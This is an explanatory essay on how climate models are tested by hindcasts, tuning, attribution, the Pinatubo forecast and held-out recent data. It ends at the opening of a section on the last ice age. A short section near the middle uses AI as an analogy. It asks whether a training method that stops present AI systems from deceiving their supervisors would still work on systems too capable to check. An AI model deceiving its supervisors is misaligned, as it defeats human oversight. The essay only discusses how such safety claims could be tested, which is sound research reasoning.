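# Climate model hindcasting as a precedent for trusting forecasts that cannot be tested in time

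## Acting on forecasts before they can be checked

Hindcasting means running a model over a past period and comparing the result with what happened. Climate scientists use it, along with several related tests, because the forecasts governments most want from them concern the end of this century. A projection for 2100 has to inform decisions about power stations, farmland and sea walls now, but the observations that could confirm or refute it will come in after those decisions have had much of their effect.

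The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares national climate policies with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. As the Mail & Guardian reported in *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP finds that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and then keep up similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses governments' climate policies, projects 2.7°C under current policies in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). It will be seventy-four years before these projections can be checked against measured temperatures, but the deadlines for action are much sooner. In the pathway with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C that UNEP assessed, emissions fall 18% below 2025 levels by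 2030 and 45% below them by 2035. Waiting for better evidence before cutting emissions would also increase warming, since every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate add around 0.1°C to the peak.

*ClimateBench v2.0*, a proposed set of standard tests for climate models, points out a difficulty other than the delay (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026). The models project into conditions that the Earth has not experienced since instrumental measurements began. A model could therefore have an excellent record over the twentieth century and still be wrong about the twenty-first, because the later climate lies outside the range in which the model has been tested.

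### What a climate model computes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. The glossary to its 2021 assessment, *AR6 WGI AnnexVII*, applies the term "climate model" to representations ranging from very simple to very detailed. The simplest track little more than the energy entering and leaving the planet. According to *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020), scientists made the first projections of temperature over time with such models in the early 1970s, and most of those models needed only two inputs: an assumed path for carbon dioxide and an estimate of how sensitive the climate is to it.

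The detailed models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes. For each short step of simulated time, the computer calculates how air, water and heat move between neighbouring boxes. Modellers call these movements "resolved" because the equations of fluid motion and the conservation of energy determine them directly.

Many processes that affect the climate are smaller than a model's grid boxes. A cloud may be only a few hundred metres across, yet clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat. Modellers handle such processes with parameterisations, simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from quantities the model does track, such as temperature and humidity. Watson-Parris and colleagues stress that even "physical" models contain many such relations, fitted to limited observations, and that growing complexity raises the risk of fitting the present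 climate too closely. Many parameterisations rest on ideas developed decades ago for boxes between 100 and 1,000 kilometres wide. The old assumptions no longer hold for boxes of about 10 kilometres, where a model resolves only some of the rising air in a storm. Modellers also tune uncertain parameters until the output matches chosen observations, so a good match to the past may partly be a result of that tuning.

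A climate model combines physical laws with formulas fitted to observations. Energy conservation will still hold in 2100, but a formula fitted to today's clouds might not.

### Forcing and the response to it

A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance imposed from outside the climate system, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²) of the planet's surface. Greenhouse gases produce a positive forcing because they trap heat that would otherwise escape to space. Aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel and forests, produce a negative forcing overall. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put the total human forcing in 2025 at 3.10 W/m² relative to 1750. Long-lived greenhouse gases contribute 3.58 W/m² and ozone 0.48, while aerosols subtract 0.96.

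Two numbers summarise how strongly the climate responds:

- The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes 70 years.
- The equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual warming after a doubling, once the climate has settled.

The ECS is larger than the TCR because the ocean absorbs heat for a very long time, which delays warming at the surface. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in the IPCC's 2021 assessment, gives a best estimate of 1.8°C for the TCR (likely range 1.4 to 2.2°C) and 3°C for the ECS (likely range 2.5 to 4°C).

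If warming grows in proportion to forcing, the TCR yields a rule that fits on one line:

warming = TCR × forcing ÷ 3.7 W/m²

Hausfather and colleagues use 3.7 W/m² for the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A forcing of that size therefore produces warming equal to the TCR, and half that forcing produces half the warming. For 2025 the calculation is 1.8 × 3.10 ÷ 3.7, or about 1.5°C. The update that provides the 3.10 W/m² figure also estimates that human-caused warming in 2025 was 1.37°C.

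This apparent success proves little. The forcing is measured from 1750 and the warming from 1850–1900, so they cover slightly different periods. The IPCC has since raised its estimate of the forcing for doubled carbon dioxide to 3.93 W/m², which lowers the result to 1.4°C. Uncertainty about the forcing since 1750 matters more, because its range of 2.35 to 3.83 W/m² could by itself put the result anywhere between 1.1 and 1.9°C. The test is also not independent, because the IPCC used observed warming as one of its lines of evidence for a TCR of 1.8°C.

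Hausfather and colleagues explain that the proportionality rule holds when forcing changes slowly and the temperature of the deep ocean stays roughly constant. Temperature does not respond at once to the jump in forcing after a volcanic eruption, and warming also lags when forcing rises very fast. Within those limits, the rule is useful for seeing how much TCR matters to a projection. If forcing reached 5.5 W/m² in 2100, a TCR of 1.8°C would mean 2.7°C of warming, while the ends of the likely range would mean 2.1°C and 3.3°C. The same emissions could therefore lead to quite different amounts of warming, and the IPCC identifies uncertainty about TCR and ECS as the main source of uncertainty in this century's temperature projections when emissions are moderate to high.

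Past warming constrains the TCR fairly well and sets a firm lower bound on the ECS. On its own, it cannot set an upper bound on the ECS, because the feedbacks that amplify warming may strengthen as the global pattern of warming changes. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers altered a model in a way that changed its ECS substantially but its TCR very little. Two models could therefore predict similar warming for the coming decades but different warming for the centuries after.

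Internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces without any change in forcing, further complicates the testing of projections. A run of warm or cool years may reflect heat moving between ocean and atmosphere and have little to do with greenhouse gases. Modellers can measure this effect inside a model by running it many times from slightly different starting points. The spread of results across this ensemble of runs shows how much chance contributes. We can observe only one history of the real climate, so ten years of observations may be too few to tell a good projection from a poor one. Hausfather and colleagues left a projection from 2007 out of their main analysis for roughly this reason.

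### Why climate differs from weather

Scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 even though weather forecasts fail after a week or two, because the two kinds of forecast depend on different things. A weather forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change, which mathematicians call an initial value problem. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the forecast is no longer useful.

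Climate is the statistics of weather over decades, which depend mainly on external conditions such as sunlight, greenhouse gases, aerosols and the Earth's orbit. Forecasting from such conditions is a boundary value problem. For example, people in Paris can predict in January that July will be warmer, regardless of today's weather, because the sun will be higher, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on 14 July. Predictions for the next few years depend on both these external conditions and the present state of the ocean.

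Gavin Schmidt (2024), in *¡AI Caramba!*, uses machine learning to show how much projecting climate differs from forecasting weather, which can be checked daily. Systems such as FourCastNet and GraphCast, trained on past weather, came close to or matched physics-based forecasts five to seven days ahead. But none of the systems he describes had inputs for greenhouse gases or the other drivers of climate, so they had no climate sensitivity, and their skill at forecasting weather gave them none at projecting climate. In his view, adding those inputs would not be enough. Weather forecasters can learn from some 45 years of forecasts and outcomes, and tomorrow's weather mostly resembles something in that record. The climate record is short, covers a narrow range of forcings, and contains nothing like the conditions expected in 2100.

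Chaos is also why scientists separate predictions from projections. In the IPCC's usage, a climate prediction (or forecast) starts from a particular state and estimates how the climate will actually evolve. A projection is the simulated response to an assumed course of emissions, which may or may not happen. UNEP's 2.8°C, 2.6°C and 2.1°C are projections that differ because they rest on different assumptions about governments, so all three could be sound.

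Acting on a projection can make it hard to test, even for someone prepared to wait. If governments respond to a projection of 2.8°C of warming by cutting emissions, warming of 2.1°C in 2100 would not show that the projection was wrong, because it assumed higher emissions. Evaluators can still test how much warming was projected for a given forcing. Hausfather and colleagues compared old projections with observations on that basis as well as on temperature alone.

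### From a test that can be run to one that cannot

Since the direct test is out of reach, climate scientists substitute others. They have developed five main practices:

- In a hindcast, they run a model over the past and compare it with the observed record.
- In an out-of-sample test, they try the model on data that played no part in building or tuning it, such as the climate of the last ice age or the years since development ended.
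- In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments, which shows where independent attempts agree and where they scatter.
- With an emergent constraint, researchers look across many models for a relation between something observable today and something projected, then use the real observation to narrow the projection.
- Finally, they take projections published decades ago and score them against what has happened since.

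In all five, people take a model's success on something they can check as evidence that it will do well on something they cannot. That success is strong evidence if the processes that produced it also govern the future. It is much weaker evidence if the success came from tuning, or if the future depends on a process that the check barely tested.

In 2010, Reto Knutti and colleagues found that climate models' skill at reproducing the present climate was only weakly related to how much warming they projected, so this skill did little to show which projections to trust. Watson-Parris and colleagues, who cite this finding, think the rapid warming since 2015 has improved matters, and they treat the link between skill and projected warming as something to test. They regard agreement with the years since 2015 as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection.

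Before CMIP6, the sixth round of the intercomparison, some centres worked to bring their models' clouds outside the tropics closer to satellite observations. The IPCC assessed with medium confidence that this work helps to explain why some of the new models had a higher climate sensitivity than their predecessors. Some of the most sensitive models in that round fit recent warming and the evidence from ancient climates less well. Better agreement with cloud observations had come with worse agreement elsewhere, which checking the clouds alone would not have revealed.

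### Two kinds of claim about AI

Decisions about artificial intelligence can run into the same timing problem. A government may have to write rules, or a company may have to decide whether to train a more powerful system, based on claims about systems that do not yet exist. Such claims can differ greatly, as two examples show.

One kind of forecast is about timing. For example, someone might forecast that by the end of 2029 an AI system will succeed at least half the time on software projects that take a skilled engineer three months. Because this forecast has a date and a threshold, researchers can measure the same ability in today's systems, plot how it has changed, and check each year whether progress matches the forecast. Like a warming projection, the forecast is conditional, since progress depends on how much money and computing power companies invest. Even if the predicted date turns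 out to be two years too early, the forecast may still have been useful to people who planned around it.

The other is a claim about whether something will carry over, such as whether a training method that reliably stops present systems from deceiving their supervisors will also work on systems so capable that those supervisors can no longer check their work. This claim has no date attached, and there is no trend to extrapolate. A hundred successes on present systems are good evidence only if whatever made the method work is still there in the stronger ones. The decisive test may also come late in a more troubling sense than in the first case, since people could already be relying on the first system strong enough to provide it.

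A warming projection gives an amount by a date, and it also assumes that scientists can work out from today's climate how feedbacks will behave in a hotter world. With AI, predicting when something will happen and predicting what will hold under new conditions can be entirely separate problems. A long record of accurate forecasts about when systems will reach new abilities would be a reason to trust the next such forecast, but not a reason to think that a safety method will still work once those systems arrive. Evidence about the safety method would more likely come from trying it under conditions it was not designed for and from understanding why it works.

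## Reproducing the observed record, and the effect of tuning

A historical hindcast covers the period since about 1850, when there were enough thermometer readings for a rough global average. Modellers supply the history of greenhouse gases, aerosols, sunlight and volcanic eruptions, and the model computes the resulting temperatures without taking the observed ones as input.

### From the control run to the comparison

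Modellers begin with a control run, in which they hold greenhouse gases, aerosols and sunlight at their levels of around 1850 and let the simulated climate settle. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) reports that this takes hundreds to thousands of simulated years, or weeks to months of real time, because the deep ocean adjusts so slowly. A simulated planet that absorbs more energy than it emits will keep warming without any forcing, and this drift would distort the hindcast. Modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado retune if the imbalance exceeds 0.1 to 0.2 W/m², according to *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017). The control run also provides a measure of internal variability, which is how much the model's temperature varies without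 any change in forcing.

Next, modellers start runs from several points in the control run and impose the forcings year by year. Each run has its own warm and cool years, and averaging the runs cancels most of them, which leaves the response to forcing. Chance typically shifts a century's warming by about ±0.1°C from one run to another, according to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017). Modellers who insisted on matching the observed warming more closely than that would be fitting noise.

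Models disagree about the planet's absolute temperature. The CMIP5 models put the pre-industrial average anywhere from 12.0 to 14.8°C, although scientists know the real value to within about half a degree. Modellers therefore compare models with observations using changes from a baseline, such as the average for 1850–1899, which removes the offset from the comparison but also hides it. They must also compare the same kind of temperature, because a model's global average usually refers to air temperature everywhere, while the observational records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface. Hausfather and colleagues put the effect of this mismatch at about 7% of the warming trend since 1970.

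Mauritsen and Roeckner compared 100 runs of the climate model from the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg with observations. The average of the runs follows the long-term warming closely, and the observed temperature only occasionally falls outside the range of the 100. An accurate model should produce this result, because the observed record should look like one more run, varying around the average as the others do.

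### Leaving out the human forcings

A good match shows that all the forcings together produce about the right warming, but not which of them caused it. Modellers therefore run the hindcast again without the human forcings. The sun varies and volcanoes erupt as they did in reality, while greenhouse gases and human aerosols stay at their 1850 levels. In these runs the temperature dips after large eruptions and recovers, but the sustained warming of the past half century appears only when modellers include the human forcings. Drawing on this and other evidence, the IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that the sun and volcanoes together changed the global temperature by between −0.1 and +0.1°C from 1850–1900 to 2010–2019, while human activity raised it by about 1.1°C.

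One might object that a model with the wrong sensitivity or the wrong aerosol forcing would compute the wrong amount of warming for each cause. Researchers avoid much of this problem by taking from the model only the pattern of each response, in space and time, and using observations to set its size:

observed change = a × greenhouse pattern + b × aerosol pattern + c × natural pattern + internal variability

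They choose the multipliers a, b and c that give the best match. If a is clearly above zero, given the size of the fluctuations in the control run, they have detected the effect of greenhouse gases. Suppose a model is too sensitive and its greenhouse response is 1.25 times the true one. The best match then comes at a = 0.8, and multiplying the model's response by a gives the correct warming due to greenhouse gases. The IPCC (2007) explained in its fourth assessment that errors in the size of a forcing or of the response should therefore not affect detection, provided the large-scale pattern is correct.

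Attribution can therefore succeed even when a model's sensitivity is some way from the true value. This makes the finding that people caused the warming more secure, but success in attribution is little reason to trust a model's projection for 2100.

### Which parameters modellers adjust

Modellers know how much the climate has warmed when they build a model, and, as Hourdin and colleagues describe, they tune its parameters once its structure is final. A match with past warming is therefore weaker evidence for a projection than it would be if they had built the model without that knowledge.

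Modellers cannot avoid tuning, because a small error in a model's clouds can shift its global temperature by as much as all the warming since 1850. The planet receives about 340 W/m² from the sun, and clouds cool it on balance by about 20 W/m², a figure uncertain by several watts. An error of 5% in that cooling is 1 W/m², which typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C.

Most of the adjustments therefore concern clouds. Modellers often adjust the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and also loses more heat to space. Modellers set the speed so that both flows are near the observed 240 W/m². They also adjust how readily droplets turn into rain, how much surrounding air mixes into a rising cloud, and how much sunlight snow and sea ice reflect. They tune single parameterisations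 first, then the atmosphere or ocean alone, and finally the coupled model.

Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters to obtain properties such as a balanced energy budget. The net flow of energy at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70% of the centres, and the global average surface temperature was one for 26%.

Several settings may meet the same tuning targets. In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues (2012) compared three versions of the Max Planck model that they had tuned differently. All three were plausible, and the choice of tuning affected climate sensitivity less than the team had expected.

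Modellers also cannot tune a model to match whatever they like. Many models produce a spurious second band of heavy tropical rain, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that tuning has not removed it. Improving one feature often worsens another. A match on a feature that no parameter controls directly is therefore better evidence than a match on the planet's energy balance, which modellers deliberately tune.

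The main danger is what Hourdin and colleagues call overtuning, in which a model gets a result right for the wrong reasons because one error offsets another. If modellers correct one error, the match with observations gets worse, so overtuning can also slow a model's improvement. History matching is meant to prevent this. Researchers repeatedly rule out parameter values whose results differ unacceptably from observations and keep all the rest, instead of searching for the best values.

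### Observed warming as a target

Modellers disagree about whether it is acceptable to tune a model to the observed warming. In the 2014 poll, 35% of the centres rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive target, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. Some modellers think the temperature record should be kept separate as an independent test, and others think it would be foolish to ignore such valuable evidence.

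When Gavin Schmidt announced his 2017 paper, he said that climate models "don't tune to 20th Century temperature trends". The editor who handled the paper wrote in a blog post, *practice and philosophy of climate* (2017), that whether models are tuned to these trends matters a good deal for interpreting their performance. The paper supports Schmidt's claim in a narrow sense. None of the six American centres used the historical temperature trend directly as a target, and none set its model's sensitivity to a value chosen beforehand.

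US modelling centres differed in how they used past warming to tune their models. At the Department of Energy, modellers adjusted the cooling effect of aerosols on clouds if it seemed too strong to be consistent with observed warming. NCAR's modellers did not tune for the historical trend, but a reasonable trend remained their primary measure of success. NASA's Goddard Institute tuned neither for sensitivity nor for hindcasts, though it fixed the aerosol effect on clouds at −1 W/m² in some versions of its model. The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory chose a version of its atmospheric model in which the ratio of forcing to sensitivity was close to that of its previous model, which had simulated past warming reasonably well. This indirect approach gave only loose control over simulated warming, as the new model warmed less than the real climate and the old one had warmed more.

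The Max Planck Institute made the observed warming an explicit target in tuning its model. In 2013 its modellers corrected several programming errors in their atmosphere model and found that its equilibrium climate sensitivity had doubled to about 7°C, because low tropical clouds now disappeared quickly as the climate warmed. The previous model, with a sensitivity of 3.5°C, had already warmed more than observed. Mauritsen and Roeckner recount that the team did not want to undo the corrections, so it decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3°C.

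Measuring ECS in the full model takes too long to repeat after every change, so the modellers ran the atmosphere alone over a fixed ocean surface, ran it again with that surface 4°C warmer, and recorded how much more energy the planet lost to space per degree. Each test took one night. The corrected model lost about half as much extra energy per degree as its predecessor, so it would have to warm about twice as far to restore the balance. Increasing the mixing of surrounding air into shallow clouds lowered the sensitivity by far the most. Two other adjustments also lowered it, but the modellers had to weigh them against the thickness of Arctic sea ice and rainfall over tropical land. The final model had an ECS of about 2.8°C, and its 100 runs are the ones that follow the observed warming so well.

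The model's match to the total warming since the nineteenth century is weak evidence that the model is right, because its developers adjusted its simulated clouds to get that match. They aimed at a single number, chosen from experience, and did not fit the temperature curve year by year. Agreement on the timing of the warming and the size of its fluctuations is better evidence, because neither was a target.

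GFDL's model shows that ranking models by their hindcasts alone can favor less realistic physics. The model warmed too little because aerosols had a strong cooling effect through its clouds. After its developers had frozen the design, researchers found that letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size made the warming more realistic, but observations of real clouds support a larger size.

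Selection can have the same effect as tuning. If modellers abandon versions that warm too much, the remaining models will agree with the record even if nobody adjusted a parameter for that purpose. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that fewer CMIP3 and CMIP5 models have very high sensitivity than one would expect if modelling choices varied at random. They think centres may have discarded such models, as happened with their own 7°C version, but they cannot establish how common this was. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that centres have generally selected models in this way, because the CMIP5 models differ widely in how much twentieth-century warming they simulate.

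### Two models with the same past

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, examined twentieth-century simulations from a wide range of models. Total human forcing differed by a factor of two between models, and those with a higher sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold. A model with high sensitivity and weak forcing can produce the same warming as one with low sensitivity and strong forcing.

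The proportionality rule, warming = TCR × forcing ÷ 3.7 W/m², shows why this matters for projections. Suppose greenhouse gases have so far added 3.4 W/m² and will eventually add 6.0 W/m², by which time cleaner air will have halved the aerosol forcing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TCR | 1.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.6 W/m² | −1.7 W/m² |
| Total forcing so far | 2.8 W/m² | 1.7 W/m² |
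| **Warming so far** | **1.2°C** | **1.2°C** |
| Later aerosol forcing | −0.3 W/m² | −0.85 W/m² |
| Later total forcing | 5.7 W/m² | 5.15 W/m² |
| **Later warming** | **2.5°C** | **3.6°C** |

The two models' simulations of past warming differ by only a few hundredths of a degree, but their projections of future warming differ by more than a degree. The extra greenhouse gases warm model A by 1.1°C and model B by 1.8°C. The loss of aerosols adds another 0.1°C in A but 0.6°C in B, because aerosols had been offsetting much more warming in B. Model B's TCR is above the IPCC's likely range, but it could not be ruled out from the total warming so far without independent evidence about aerosols.

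Kiehl's finding does not show that modellers adjusted aerosols to get the right answer. Schmidt and colleagues argue that in any set of models that match the same warming, those with higher sensitivity must have weaker forcing, whatever their makers intended. They also consider the relation between sensitivity and aerosol forcing too weak to indicate general tuning, with correlations of only 0.24 in CMIP3 and 0.19 in CMIP5. Still, the compensation poses the same problem for anyone using the projections, whether it was deliberate or accidental.

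The timing of warming can distinguish models that produce the same total warming. Aerosol forcing grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. When greenhouse forcing rises by 1 W/m² and aerosol forcing holds steady, model A warms by 0.4°C and model B by 0.7°C.

Mauritsen and Roeckner tested this with a simple model with one layer for the surface and one for the deep ocean. When they gave it an ECS of 7°C, it warmed about 0.5°C more than the real climate. Strengthening the peak aerosol forcing from −0.65 to about −1.5 W/m² corrected the overall warming, but made the simulated climate too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Several of the more sensitive CMIP6 models behave the same way. However, if the geographical pattern of warming delays the response more than their model assumes, a high ECS could still be compatible with a realistic history, because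 the TCR would be lower.

Matching the full temperature curve is therefore a stricter test than matching the total warming, but still an incomplete one. Mauritsen and Roeckner write that a reasonable match with the record is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection.

### Whether tuned data can confirm a model

Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also count in its favour, because that would count the same evidence twice. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013) reject this as a general rule in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*. They first argue that, since no climate model is correct in every detail, evidence can only confirm that a model is adequate for some purpose, such as predicting the change in average temperature over the next fifty years to within half a degree under a given emissions scenario.

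Their argument uses Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first. Their example model is a straight line plus random error, where the slope and the starting height can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving sixteen possible lines. Tuning means finding the line that makes the data most probable. The same calculation shows that the data confirm that line over the other fifteen, so tuning and confirmation are one operation and don't use the evidence twice.

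It is harder to say whether the data also support the general model, a straight line with any settings, over a rival. The philosopher John Worrall, whom Steele and Werndl discuss, holds that evidence used to construct a specific version of an accepted general theory supports only that version, and adds no support for the theory itself. Steele and Werndl reply that the general model can gain support too. The Bayesian calculation averages the probability of the data over all the model's possible settings, weighting each setting by how plausible it was before the data were considered.

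Suppose, as an invented example, that one climate model can match the record only with an aerosol forcing near −1 W/m², which earlier evidence made 50% likely, and that another needs −2 W/m², which was 5% likely. Suppose also that the record has a probability of 0.8 under either model with the right forcing, and close to zero otherwise. Averaged over the possible forcings, weighted by how likely each was, the record's probability is 0.4 under the first model and 0.04 under the second. After tuning, the two match the record equally well, but the record is still ten-to-one evidence for the first, because the second matches it only with a forcing that was improbable on earlier evidence.

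This argument works only if the evidence about aerosols did not come from the temperature record. Steele and Werndl accept that evidence already used to set the initial probabilities cannot count again. They also discuss doubts about whether past data are relevant to a different future, and whether evidence can raise confidence in a model as such when scientists have not thought of all the alternatives. In their view, strong claims of confirmation may well fail for these reasons, but not because of double-counting.

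The philosopher Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 with a more modest form of the scientists' position. He accepted that tuned data can provide some support for a model, but argued that in cases such as climate modelling a successful prediction can provide more. The compensating errors described above are a good reason to agree. Modellers can often adjust a model with faulty clouds until it reproduces the total warming, so that match does little to distinguish faulty models from sound ones. A faulty model is less likely to match data it was not tuned to fit.

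In a later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), Steele and Werndl argue that cross-validation supports part of the case for testing models on data not used to fit them. In cross-validation, researchers fit a model to some of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat the procedure with a different portion held back. A model that has only matched chance features of the data it was fitted to will do badly on the portions held back.

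The two positions are compatible, because how much a match should raise confidence depends on how easily a wrong model could have produced it. By that standard, the Max Planck model's agreement with total warming is weak support for its sensitivity, and its agreement with the timing of that warming is stronger support.

To apply this standard, outsiders need to know what each centre tuned to, and centres did not have to document this for CMIP5. Hourdin and colleagues asked centres to state, from CMIP6 onwards, how far they had used the observed warming. Even an honest statement may be incomplete, because developers have known the twentieth-century record for their whole careers, and it can influence choices that nobody thinks of as tuning. Observations made after those choices avoid this problem, so the years after 2014, when the CMIP6 hindcasts end, are especially useful.

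## Testing models on conditions they were not fitted to

The surest way to keep an outcome from influencing a model is to publish the forecast before the outcome occurs. Climate modellers can seldom do this and see the result within a few years, but they could after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991.

### The Pinatubo forecast

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and left a haze of reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Early measurements suggested a forcing about 1.7 times that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón. James Hansen's team at NASA's Goddard Institute put this estimate into the model it had already used to project greenhouse warming. In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) forecast about half a degree of cooling, beginning late in 1991 and peaking late in 1992. They expected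 the cooling to outweigh the warming from the developing El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and record warmth to return later in the 1990s.

In December 1991, Hansen told the Los Angeles Times that without substantial cooling over the next two years, "our global climate models are wrong". *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* (Christian Science Monitor, 1992) noted that forecasts of man-made warming would take many years to check, while the cooling forecast would take only a year or two.

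The cooling after the Pinatubo eruption came when predicted. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 1996) found that it peaked at 0.5°C between September and November 1992. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a 1993 news item in *Science*, had already reported from the year-end figures that the cooling was on schedule.

The model got some details wrong. It cooled the surface somewhat more than the real eruption did, and its stratosphere, which the haze warmed by a few degrees, returned to normal too soon. Hansen, Sato and colleagues traced the second error to the particles. The team had assumed that they would shrink within six months, as one set of measurements had shown after El Chichón, but Pinatubo's particles grew for about a year. The error therefore came from the forcing supplied to the model, not from the model's response to it. Early 1992 and early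 1993 were also about 0.4°C warmer than the model predicted, with the extra warmth over Asia and North America. One possible reason is that the model held ocean currents fixed, so it could not simulate an El Niño. Another is chance, because temperatures vary most in northern winters.

Some cooling after Pinatubo was fairly easy to predict, since the five largest eruptions since 1880, including Pinatubo, cooled the planet by about 0.25°C on average. The timing and amount were harder to predict, and the model did well on both. But the haze cleared long before the ocean could adjust to it, so the cooling depended only weakly on equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), and a model with the wrong ECS could have made nearly the same forecast.

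The eruption was more informative about one of the processes behind that sensitivity. Cooler air holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so an initial cooling leads to more cooling. If relative humidity stays constant, physicists expect each degree of change to alter the water vapour enough to add another 0.4 of a degree. That 0.4 adds another 0.16, and so on, until the total reaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or nearly 1.7 times the initial change.

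After Pinatubo erupted, the atmosphere lost roughly 3% of its water vapour. Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002), in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, checked that their model reproduced this drying. They then compared runs with and without the water vapour feedback, which showed how much the drying had amplified the cooling. Del Genio (2002), in *The dust settles on water vapor feedback*, judged that the model had reproduced the feedback accurately and concluded that greenhouse warming should also produce a substantial water vapour feedback.

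Soden and colleagues already knew how much the Earth had cooled, so their test was a hindcast. It is still good evidence, because they tested a single process that also operates when the air warms. The test does not settle how clouds will respond to warming, which accounts for most of the disagreement over climate sensitivity.

Pinatubo can no longer serve as an unseen test, because developers have known the outcome for three decades and a machine-learning model may have trained on it. The ClimateBench v2 tests still include the eruption, but Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that a machine-learning model could match the cooling by overfitting. As a partial safeguard, they check that the cooling and the loss of sunlight at the surface occur together in the right proportions.

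### A decade held in reserve

ClimateBench v2, by Watson-Parris and colleagues, reserves all the years since 2015 for testing because modelling centres developed and tuned the current CMIP6 models against earlier observations. Nearly a third of all warming to date has happened in those years. Anyone who submits a machine-learning model must declare its training data and attest that none of it came from the reserved years. If a centre used those years to tune a CMIP7 model, that model's scores will be marked with an asterisk.

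To estimate how much another decade of data would help, the team treated a simulated history from a full Norwegian climate model as the observed record. They fitted a much simpler model to it, leaving climate sensitivity and the strength of aerosol forcing uncertain. With the record up to 2014, many combinations of these two values fitted about equally well, for the reason given in the previous section, and the resulting estimates of warming by 2050 spanned almost a degree. Adding the years from 2015 to 2025 ruled out many of these combinations and cut the variance of the estimates by 42 to 54%, depending on which of three simulated histories the team used. The remaining estimates centred on the warming that the Norwegian model simulated.

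Those percentages are cuts in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the spread of estimates narrows by only 24 to 32%. A range 1°C wide would shrink to between 0.68 and 0.76°C. Even this is probably too favourable, because the calculation treats several related measurements as independent and allows for only two uncertain quantities. The team describes the result as an illustration of how the decade helps, not as a precise estimate.

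Almost all the information came from how much warmer the decade was, on average, than the years before it. The trend within the decade was of little use because internal variability dominates trends over so short a period.

That leaves a single number, and Watson-Parris and colleagues caution that one observed value can falsify a model but cannot reliably rank models. Suppose, as an invented example, that forcing warmed the decade by 0.50°C and that internal variability typically shifts the result by 0.05°C either way. Model A gives the correct 0.50°C and model B gives 0.60°C. Model B will look better if internal variability pushes the observed warming above 0.55°C, which would happen about one time in six. A model that gives 0.80°C would still fail, because internal variability could not plausibly explain so large an error.

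To compare models, the team therefore scores many values, including yearly temperatures, rainfall, sea ice and flows of energy. Each model supplies several runs, and the score for each value is:

average distance of the runs from the observation − half the average distance between the runs

Lower scores are better. The first term alone would favour a model whose runs cluster around one best guess. The second term corrects for this, so over many values the best score goes to a model whose runs vary as much as the real climate does.

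In a trial, the team scored 24 CMIP6 models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the performance of the median model. Scores for global temperature ranged from −2.6 to +0.7. A forecast of no warming scored between −1.5 and −1.8 on the surface temperature measures, so at least one of the models did worse. Three models warmed much too fast. A simple method that multiplies a fixed geographical pattern by the expected global warming scored 0.3 to 0.4, better than the median full model. These temperature scores are based on only eight yearly values, because the observational record used in the trial stopped in 2022.

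Satellites have measured a growing gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits. Every model in the trial underestimated the increase since 2015 by about half, which should worry modellers more than the previous result. Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed this shared error.

The trial also had a problem with forcing, as the Pinatubo forecast did. The simulations leave out the 2020 cut in the sulphur content of ship fuel, which reduced reflective aerosols, and the 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai, which injected water vapour into the stratosphere. Both may have affected the observed temperature, and the scoring would count any such effect as model error. Comparing a model with the real world always tests the model together with the forcing its users supplied. CMIP7 will include both changes, which should make the next round of scores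 easier to interpret.

### The last ice age

The climate doesn't have time to settle after a volcanic eruption or within a single decade, so neither tests equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) closely. To test it, researchers use periods when conditions stayed different for much longer.

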